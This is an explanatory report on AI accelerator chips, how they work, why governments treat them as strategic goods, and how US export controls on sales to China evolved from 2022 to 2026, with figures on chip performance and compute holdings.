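# Why advanced AI chips are treated as a strategic resource, and how their trade is policed

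## What AI accelerators are, how they are sold and how exports are controlled

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. The American company Nvidia leads the market, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes its chips. AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design rival products. AI companies use accelerators by the tens of thousands, in data centres they own or rent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators to China, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to computing time that Chinese companies rent on chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Whether a sale is legal depends on the chip's speed, its destination and its eventual user.

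### The work an accelerator does

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjust until the model predicts text well. To process a sentence, a computer turns it into numbers, multiplies those by the weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the process. Few of these multiplications depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel, while an ordinary computer's central processor handles far fewer at a time. Nvidia's accelerators developed from graphics chips, which compute the many points of a picture in parallel, and the industry still calls them GPUs (graphics processing units).

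Training sets the weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The chips must constantly exchange results, and at that scale their arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, waiting for data.

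Inference, or running a finished model, leaves the weights fixed. In the first stage, "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, "decode", the model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token.

Generating text for one user demands far more of a chip's memory than of its arithmetic. For a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, the chip must read 70 gigabytes to produce each token. The memory of an Nvidia H100 delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to do this at most 48 times a second. The arithmetic for a token takes only about 140 billion operations, two per weight, which the H100 could do some 14,000 times a second at its peak speed. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users together, so that each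 reading of the weights serves them all. Even so, a chip that is a poor choice for training because its arithmetic speed is modest can be a good one for decode if its memory is fast.

### Inside the package

An AI chip is usually several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and consists of memory dies stacked to fit more capacity into a small area. Connecting the two takes thousands of very fine wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry, so both rest on an interposer, a thin base of silicon with dense copper wiring. Assembling these parts is a separate and difficult manufacturing step called advanced packaging.

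Packaging also limits how powerful an accelerator can be. According to Epoch AI, a single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A failure late in packaging wastes all the good silicon already in the package, which is one reason few firms do this work at scale.

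Accelerators rarely work alone. The US chip industry's trade association describes computing, memory and networking chips together as the backbone of AI systems (SIA, 2025). A typical server holds eight accelerators, and Nvidia's largest standard rack links 72 so closely that they can work almost as one machine.

### Putting a number on a chip's power

US rules rank accelerators by total processing performance (TPP):

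TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Halving the length typically doubles the speed, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score whichever number format a manufacturer advertises. In the regulation, the formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of combined multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is needed because each step is two operations. Data sheet speeds already include both operations, so a calculation that starts from a data sheet omits the 2.

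TPP is calculated from a chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia's data sheets often list a speed twice as high, which holds only if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. The A100's dense speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992. The H100 reaches about 989 trillion, which gives 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit within the US limits of the time, reaches 148 trillion, which gives 2,368.

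| Chip | First deliveries | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 40 or 80 GB | up to 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | up to 192 GB | about 8 TB/s |
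| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | about 2,250 | about 54,000 | up to 288 GB | about 8 TB/s |

These are Nvidia's peak figures for the fastest server versions. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they share a logic die, but the H200 has more and faster memory. The rules take the highest result from any number format, so the B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations a second (13,500 × 4 = 54,000) and is higher than its 16-bit speed would give. Nvidia's newer Rubin generation makes up part of its 2026 output.

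Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in an order. The November 2026 rule on rented computing also uses a total, set at 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Dividing 12 million by 15,824, the TPP of one such chip, gives 758. The same total equals 222 B300s or more than 5,000 H20s.

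### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

Analysts compare companies or countries by converting their chips into H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, has about two thirds of an H100's peak speed, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts three Trainium2 chips as two H100-equivalents. Its estimate of 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic therefore comes to nearly 870,000 H100-equivalents.

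Totals in H100-equivalents are less precise than they look. Most companies do not publish how many accelerators they sell, so You and colleagues often have to estimate the number from revenue and an assumed price. The conversion to H100s also varies between studies. You and colleagues compare chips at a precision of 8 bits or more, which makes a B300 worth about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei uses the ratio of TPP instead, which counts the B300's 4-bit speed and makes it worth 3.4. Two totals should therefore be compared only if they use the same convention.

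Either way, the comparison is theoretical and ignores memory, which can matter a great deal. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so in the example of the 70-billion-weight model its maximum speed for a single user is 57 tokens a second, against 48 for the H100. For training, the H20 remains far weaker. BIS took some account of memory in January 2026, when it eased its policy on certain sales to China and set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP.

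H100-equivalents also leave out networking. Huawei's chips are individually weak, but its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them in one high-speed group, and Epoch AI considers this the area where the company competes best with Nvidia. Software favors Nvidia, whose programming system, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's CANN, and programs on Nvidia hardware tend to reach more of the hardware's theoretical speed. An H100-equivalent of Huawei chips therefore probably does less useful work than an actual H100. The measure can reliably show a twentyfold difference between two producers, but not a difference of 20 percent.

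### From the designer to the tenant

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys a server with eight H200s. Nvidia designed the chip in California and ordered the logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. It deals with the designer and cannot directly see which firms will later buy the finished product. Some accelerators have a middleman between the designer and the foundry. Google designs the general architecture of its own chip, the TPU, but You and colleagues describe how Broadcom, another chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC.

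A foundry can also be wrong about who it is working for. Epoch AI recounts that when analysts took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers. US rules had for years required TSMC to get a licence before making such dies for Huawei.

Once the dies and the memory are in one package, Nvidia sells the accelerators to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which adds processors, network cards and cooling. Nvidia may learn the name of the intended final customer, but unless it deals with that customer directly, it relies on what the server maker tells it. Some of the largest cloud companies buy more directly.

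The server maker can sell straight to the operator of a data centre or to a distributor, who resells. If it sells to a distributor, it sees only a purchase order and a declaration of where the goods will go. Only the distributor sees the buyer who pays and takes delivery, and that buyer may be another reseller. Diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared or permitted, is easiest at this stage. A server of this kind is compact and valuable. A single H100 costs more than $20,000 according to You and colleagues, so eight cost more than $160,000, before counting the rest of the machine.

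The last link involves no shipment, because an operator rents computing time to tenants, who upload their data and programs and use the chips over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, calls this remote access and reports that BIS used to treat it as outside export law, since the operator sends the tenant no goods, software or technology. The operator knows who holds the account and who pays the bill, but may not know whose model is being trained. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has considered that a tenant from an unrestricted country may be training a model for a Chinese company.

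Each firm in the chain therefore knows its own customer but has mostly second-hand information about anyone further along. Nvidia has the most influence over supply but is far removed from the tenant. The operator, who can check the tenant, may be a small foreign company with no US office.

### What US export law covers

The American rules are called the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first has to find out whether they cover an item. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, applies them to everything inside the United States and to goods of US origin wherever they are. It also applies them to foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. The rules also cover certain foreign goods made with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts.

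This code defines an export as a shipment out of the United States and a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. It also covers in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur may need American permission to sell a server to another firm in the city. The code treats goods sent through a third country as an export to their final destination, so an indirect route does not avoid the controls.

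Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to ship H200s from the United States to a user in China can get a case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. An application to ship the same chips to the same user from Taiwan or Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

The foreign direct product rule brings goods made abroad under the code. It applies when a foreign-made item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Chip design relies heavily on American software, and advanced foundries rely on American machines. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a legal commentary, notes that the rule can cover an item that is made wholly outside the United States and never enters the country.

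BIS has several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced computing covers accelerators bound for anywhere in the world. A commenter on the 2022 controls warned that such broad coverage, especially of less sensitive goods, would lead foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American content. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS refused to narrow the rule but promised to watch for that effect.

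### When a sale needs a licence

If export rules cover an item, the seller must check whether the particular transaction needs an export licence, which is government permission for a given shipment, buyer or use. Coverage does not by itself prohibit the transaction. Whether a licence is needed depends partly on the item's code in the Commerce Control List, which is 3A090 for advanced accelerators and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A licence exception may let a sale go ahead without an application if the seller meets set conditions.

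If the seller has to apply, BIS reviews the request under a stated policy. A presumption of approval means the applicant should expect approval unless officials find a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. A presumption of denial means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which in practice comes close to a ban. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of denial as the policy for most sales of advanced accelerators to China.

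The main restricted destinations are the 22 members of Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba among them. BIS names Macau separately and treats Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shanghai faces the same restrictions on buying accelerators as its parent.

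The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The requirement applies whenever one of them is a party to the deal, whether as purchaser, intermediary or end user. BIS confirmed in 2023 that a listing alone has no effect on goods that the code does not cover. For some listed organisations, BIS has therefore added footnotes that extend the foreign direct product rule to a wider range of goods made abroad.

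Much of this depends on what the seller knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes having good reason to know, so a seller who ignores an obvious warning sign cannot plead ignorance. Because most information about later buyers in the chain is second-hand, this definition determines how much a seller must find out.

### A chip from Taiwan, sold in Malaysia

The H200s in the Malaysian server contain logic dies that TSMC made in Taiwan with American equipment, from a design that Nvidia drew up with American software. The foreign direct product rule therefore covers the chips from the start, even if they never pass through the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that they remain covered after a foreign company builds them into a foreign server, so the server maker cannot avoid the rule by arguing that the product is now Taiwanese.

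Shipping the server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export. Since 19 November 2026 it has needed a licence, because BIS considers Malaysia to have a raised risk of diversion. BIS reviews applications case by case. If the buyer were the local branch of an American cloud company, the seller could ship without a licence in return for monthly reports. But if it were a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the presumption of denial would apply.

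The obligations continue after delivery. If the operator sells the server to another Malaysian firm, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs separate permission. If the operator keeps the server and later uses it in a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese parents, the operator must then ask BIS for authorisation, even though the chips have not left the building.

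## Why governments treat these chips as strategic goods

Governments have called goods strategic for centuries without agreeing on a test. The label often goes to anything an army uses, which would cover rifles as well as AI chips. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a narrower definition. An asset is strategic if firms and individual branches of the military, left to themselves, would handle it in a way that weakens the nation against its rivals. The two political scientists write this as a product:

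strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. Nationalisation is how much the externality helps or hurts one nation relative to its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

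The factors multiply, so a zero on any of them makes the product zero. Infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so its externality is negligible. The international fusion project ITER has enormous barriers to entry, but 35 nations take part and will share the gains, so it fails on nationalisation.

An AI accelerator scores well on all three. Suppose Nvidia sells H200s to a Chinese cloud company and both firms gain. If the chips later help the Chinese military, the United States suffers a harm that neither firm included in the price, and China benefits.

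### Barriers, spillovers and dependence

Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of the externality. In a "cumulative" industry, experience and scale protect the leaders from newcomers. They cite aircraft engines, where Chinese manufacturers still trail the top producers despite state support. "Infrastructure" assets, such as nineteenth-century railways, raise productivity far beyond the firms that pay for them. "Dependency" arises when a good has few suppliers and no ready substitute. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade cut off Germany's explosives makers from that supply during the war.

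Ding and Dafoe find all three in computer chips, but the infrastructure argument fits accelerators least well. It depends on private investors spending too little because others collect much of the benefit. According to some research they cite, chip firms capture most of the gains from their own R&D, and American cloud companies now buy accelerators in enormous numbers without a government programme. The benefits also cross borders easily, since a firm in Brazil can use a model that runs in Virginia.

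Countries can depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips as they do for oil, the classic strategic commodity, but chips are not used up the way oil is. Japan got 80 percent of its oil from the United States before the embargo of 1941, and its forces then burned through their reserves. An AI chip keeps working for years after its maker stops selling. An embargo on chips therefore limits how fast a country can add computing power, but the country can keep using the chips it already has.

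Different forms of externality can also justify opposite policies. Dependency gives the leading country a reason to withhold the good, while cumulative advantage gives it a reason to sell as much as possible, because revenue pays for developing the next generation. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking machines, a market in which American firms had about half of world sales. Export controls would use that position against China, but could also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors.

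A government can also define strategic goods too broadly. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. According to Ding and Dafoe, the United States depended on Japan for only a few specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics, and the limits held back new European suppliers that would have reduced that dependence. A threshold based on TPP is more precise than a rule covering a whole industry, but gaming chips, which the 2022 controls largely exempted, have since become powerful enough to make the distinction between them and strategic chips less clear.

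### What makes a chokepoint

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can use trade to coerce others. Companies looking for efficiency route their business through a few central intermediaries, or hubs. A government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, a messaging service based near Brussels that some 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments, and a bank that loses access to it has almost no alternative.

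The government also needs laws and agencies that can exploit the position. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect vast amounts of information from American internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. The oil market has no equivalent hub, because a buyer refused by one seller can turn to another.

Several of the most important hubs of chip production are outside the United States, in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over much of what they make. Farrell writes in the newsletter Programmable Mutter that the rule was obscure until officials in the first Trump administration expanded it. BIS still needs cooperation from foreign companies and governments to enforce the claim.

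Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a leading share of the market. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent. China also has a chokepoint by this test, since it refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

The analogy with SWIFT fails once a chip has been delivered. A bank needs the messaging service for every payment, so whoever controls the service has a chance to see and stop each one. A chip's owner can resell it or rent it out without going back to Nvidia or TSMC, so the chokepoint, though strong for chips still to be made, is weak for those already sold.

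Using a chokepoint also encourages the target to find a way around it. Germany, for example, developed synthetic nitrogen, without which it might have lost the First World War much earlier. Farrell and Newman report that Beijing appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips when Washington moved in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers. Others note that China had been working towards independence long before the 2022 controls, so it is hard to say how much of its effort those controls caused.

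### Why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties that the others lack:

- **Detectability:** large-scale AI work needs big data centres full of physical equipment.
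- **Excludability:** a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on and still keep it.
- **Quantifiability:** regulators can count chips and measure their speed, but have no comparable unit for talent.
- **Concentrated supply:** a few companies control essential steps in production.

These properties hold better for a data centre than for a single server, which fits in a crate. Renting weakens excludability, because a tenant can use a chip without possessing it. Counting chips also reveals little about their use. Sastry and colleagues say that most AI compute goes to inference, and the same accelerator can train a language model one week and choose advertisements the next. Their argument also assumes that more compute makes AI systems more capable or more widely used, which is a separate and disputed question.

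### The bottlenecks in production

The first bottleneck is lithography, the step that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that use it. Each machine creates the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so the machine directs it with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML and its partners took decades to make the machines reliable enough for factory use, and a new entrant would have to reproduce the partners' expertise as well as the machine.

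Some accelerators can be made without EUV. TSMC made the A100 on a "7-nanometre" process (the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement) using older deep ultraviolet machines, which Nikon in Japan also sells. The H100 and later Nvidia accelerators come from processes that use EUV.

At the next stage, fabrication, TSMC dominates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a database of the parts that leading designers consume, counts advanced logic wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre classes. Samsung and Intel are its closest rivals. A new plant costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its owner then has to learn how to run it with few defects. A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

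share of working dies ≈ e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Accelerators have large dies, around 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 percent of such dies have no defect, compared with only 9 percent at 0.3. Designers can save some defective dies by switching off the damaged units, but the difference in yield is still expensive. Manufacturers reduce defects by processing huge numbers of wafers and tracing what went wrong, so the company with the most customers gets the most practice.

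High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. To make it, a manufacturer grinds each memory die very thin, runs thousands of vertical connections through it and stacks it on others. Small error rates compound with each layer, so if each layer of a 12-die stack succeeds 98 percent of the time, 78 percent of the stacks work, but at 95 percent only 54 percent do. A new supplier's memory must also pass the accelerator designer's tests before the supplier can sell it in volume.

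TSMC is also the main supplier of advanced packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Its monopoly here is less complete than ASML's because competitors such as Intel and the Taiwanese company ASE have relevant technology. But newcomers still have to practise on expensive parts, and a designer who changes supplier may have to alter the chip to suit the new process.

The scarcest component in AI chips can change from year to year, and a count of chips does not show which one it is. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters seeking licences to sell H200s to China must show that the sales will not reduce capacity for American customers. Two H200s contain 282 GB of high-bandwidth memory, almost as much as the 288 GB in one B300. If memory is the scarce part, making two H200s for China could mean one fewer B300 for an American buyer. If packaging is scarcer, the number of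 H200s that displaces one B300 will be different.

Nvidia's software, CUDA, is another kind of bottleneck. Nvidia released it in 2007 for its own chips, and programmers have since built many tools on it. A company that switches to other hardware may have to rewrite and retest much of its code. Most customers therefore stay, which gives programmers another reason to write for Nvidia first.

The largest buyers can afford alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its hardware research, reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of total computing power at just over 60 percent, a smaller share than in Fishman's figure. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

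This competition does little to weaken American control, because Google, Amazon and Broadcom are also American, and their chips depend on TSMC and high-bandwidth memory too. A Chinese company that gave up CUDA would still need someone to manufacture its chips, and manufacturing is the more serious bottleneck. The United States is exposed as well, because an earthquake or a war in Taiwan would interrupt its chip supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research on countries' access to AI, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

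### Who holds the compute

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI calculated these shares in October 2026 by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. Because the method is based on goods crossing borders, it estimates where chips are located, regardless of who owns them.

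The international product codes used in customs data are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a site that charts trade statistics, so analysts have to infer what a shipment contained. Their estimates also depend on which country's records they use. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

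Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated than their location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

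The share located in the United States (72 percent) and the share owned by five companies (71 percent) are close only by coincidence. An American company's data centre in Ireland, for example, counts towards the second but not the first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the ownership estimate, which starts from chip sellers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median. Sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, so some of the chips counted are weeks or months away from use.

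Companies that rent chips also do some of the computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, and the estimate assigns those chips to the cloud companies. It also doesn't count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward those companies' totals.

The 5 percent also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million. Adding the median would then raise China's share to roughly 8 percent, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13 percent, still far behind the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's separate data on large computing clusters, also treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

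### How quickly a stock of chips ages

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a large purchase today will soon be small compared with new sales.

Suppose a country buys 100,000 H100-equivalents in a year when the world buys 1 million. If world sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they reach about 39 million four years later. Although every chip still works, the original purchase then equals 0.26 percent of a year's sales, down from 10 percent.

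At this growth rate, each year's sales are 40 percent of the next year's, so everything ever sold adds up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or 1.67 times the latest year's sales. The latest year therefore accounts for 60 percent of the world's stock, and the latest two years for 84 percent.

A country that can keep buying new chips can overtake one with a large head start within a year. One country might own 10 percent of the world's compute and lose all access to new chips, while another owns none but can buy 10 percent of everything sold from then on. After one year, the first would have 4 percent of the world's stock and the second 6 percent. After two years, they would have 1.6 and 8.4 percent.

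The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Annual growth in compute sold | Relative shrinkage of a fixed purchase over four years | Latest year's share of the total stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 33 percent |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 50 percent |
| 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 60 percent |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 67 percent |

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, but the trend is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. If the industry stopped growing, a stockpile would keep its relative value until the chips wore out, and controlling new sales would be much less effective.

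As long as growth continues, a government that controls new supply can tolerate some past mistakes. A stockpile that a rival built up before a ban soon matters less, and approving a single shipment concedes much less than giving ongoing permission to buy. Governments are interested in lithography machines and memory for the same reason, because chip sellers can't cut off supply to a country that can make its own accelerators.

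However, chips age in this way only relative to newer ones. A cluster that could train a certain model in 2022 can still train it, and better algorithms may let it train a stronger one. A state competing for the most capable AI has to keep pace with new chip sales, but one that wants a particular military or surveillance system needs only enough chips for that system, however many its rivals have.

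### What this means for the A100

The A100 was Nvidia's leading accelerator when Washington imposed its first controls in October 2022. According to Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, not counting the A800, a version for China. Those chips have as much computing power as about 282,000 H100s. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom ships that much computing power in Google's TPUs in 13 days.

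Those A100s made up only about 1.4 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company trying to match the leading AI developers would gain little from a few thousand more. It would need about 2,400 A100s to reach the 12 million TPP in the November rule, more than ten times as many chips as it would need with B300s, and it would have to power and connect them all.

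The A100 is less outdated for running a finished model than for training one. Its 80 GB version can hold the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, and its memory speed limits it to about 28 tokens a second for one user. That is 60 percent of the H100's speed, although the A100 has only 32 percent of the H100's TPP. An army or police force could still use A100s to run a model of that size on its own premises.

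## How the US rules have changed since 2022

BIS has revised its chip rules repeatedly since 2022, often because sellers or Chinese buyers had found a legal way around the previous version. At first, Nvidia made chips for China that fell below each set of limits. Later, Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. The second Trump administration has loosened some of the rules.

### October 2022: limits on speed and interconnect

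On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell an accelerator to China if the chip had both a TPP of at least 4,800 (BIS adopted the term TPP a year later) and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters most in training, when thousands of chips have to share their results. The A100 only just met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

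BIS later said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The same package limited sales of chipmaking machines. It also restricted what Americans anywhere in the world could do to support Chinese chipmaking, even when no goods covered by US export law were involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

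Because a chip had to reach both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering either one. It kept processing performance the same, cut the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold. A slower interconnect makes training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

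### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS dropped the interconnect test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to trigger the licence requirement, which stopped free sales of the A800 and H800. But with a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could have ordered a larger number of small chips and connected them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic die in square millimetres

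A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its performance density is 5.92 or higher. To stay below that density, a designer has to spread modest performance over a large, expensive die.

BIS also created a "grey zone" for data centre chips somewhat below these limits. It covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers must notify BIS before shipping such a chip to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that BIS can then restrict it.

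| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 thresholds | Licence for China under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which avoided even the grey zone. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the H100's large 814-square-millimetre die with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. BIS no longer measured interconnect speed and did not yet measure memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full interconnect and faster memory than the H100 has. Similarly, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP above 4,800, so the company introduced a Chinese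 version, the 4090D, just below that threshold.

The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because BIS had seen Chinese organisations use third countries to obtain restricted chips. The rule also began to require a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was. These changes took effect on 17 November 2023.

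Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list of countries, and they soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule prohibited unlicensed exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not specify whether that included chips on which a Chinese company only rented computing time.

### Memory and foundries

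In December 2024 BIS extended its controls from finished accelerators to their parts. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The new rule controlled high-bandwidth memory that delivered more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that all such memory then in production exceeded. This gave BIS a way to hold back Chinese accelerators as well as American ones, because Huawei depended on memory from South Korea.

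The control applied to memory stacks sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor counted as part of the accelerator, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its 96 gigabytes of memory.

A second rule on production followed in January 2025, after TSMC's dies were found in Huawei's accelerators. BIS told foundries and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip they handled was a restricted data centre chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the chip's designer, or if the designer came from a trusted country and met certain conditions. It was also enough for the foundry, or a packaging firm on BIS's approved list, to attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most phone chips are under that limit, but large accelerators such as the A100, which has 54 billion, are over it.

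Designers were slow to get approval. In April 2026, BIS postponed a transitional deadline in the rule from that month to the end of the year, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications (BIS, 2026). The attestations were a bigger weakness. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes them as self-certification that allowed foundries and packaging firms to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

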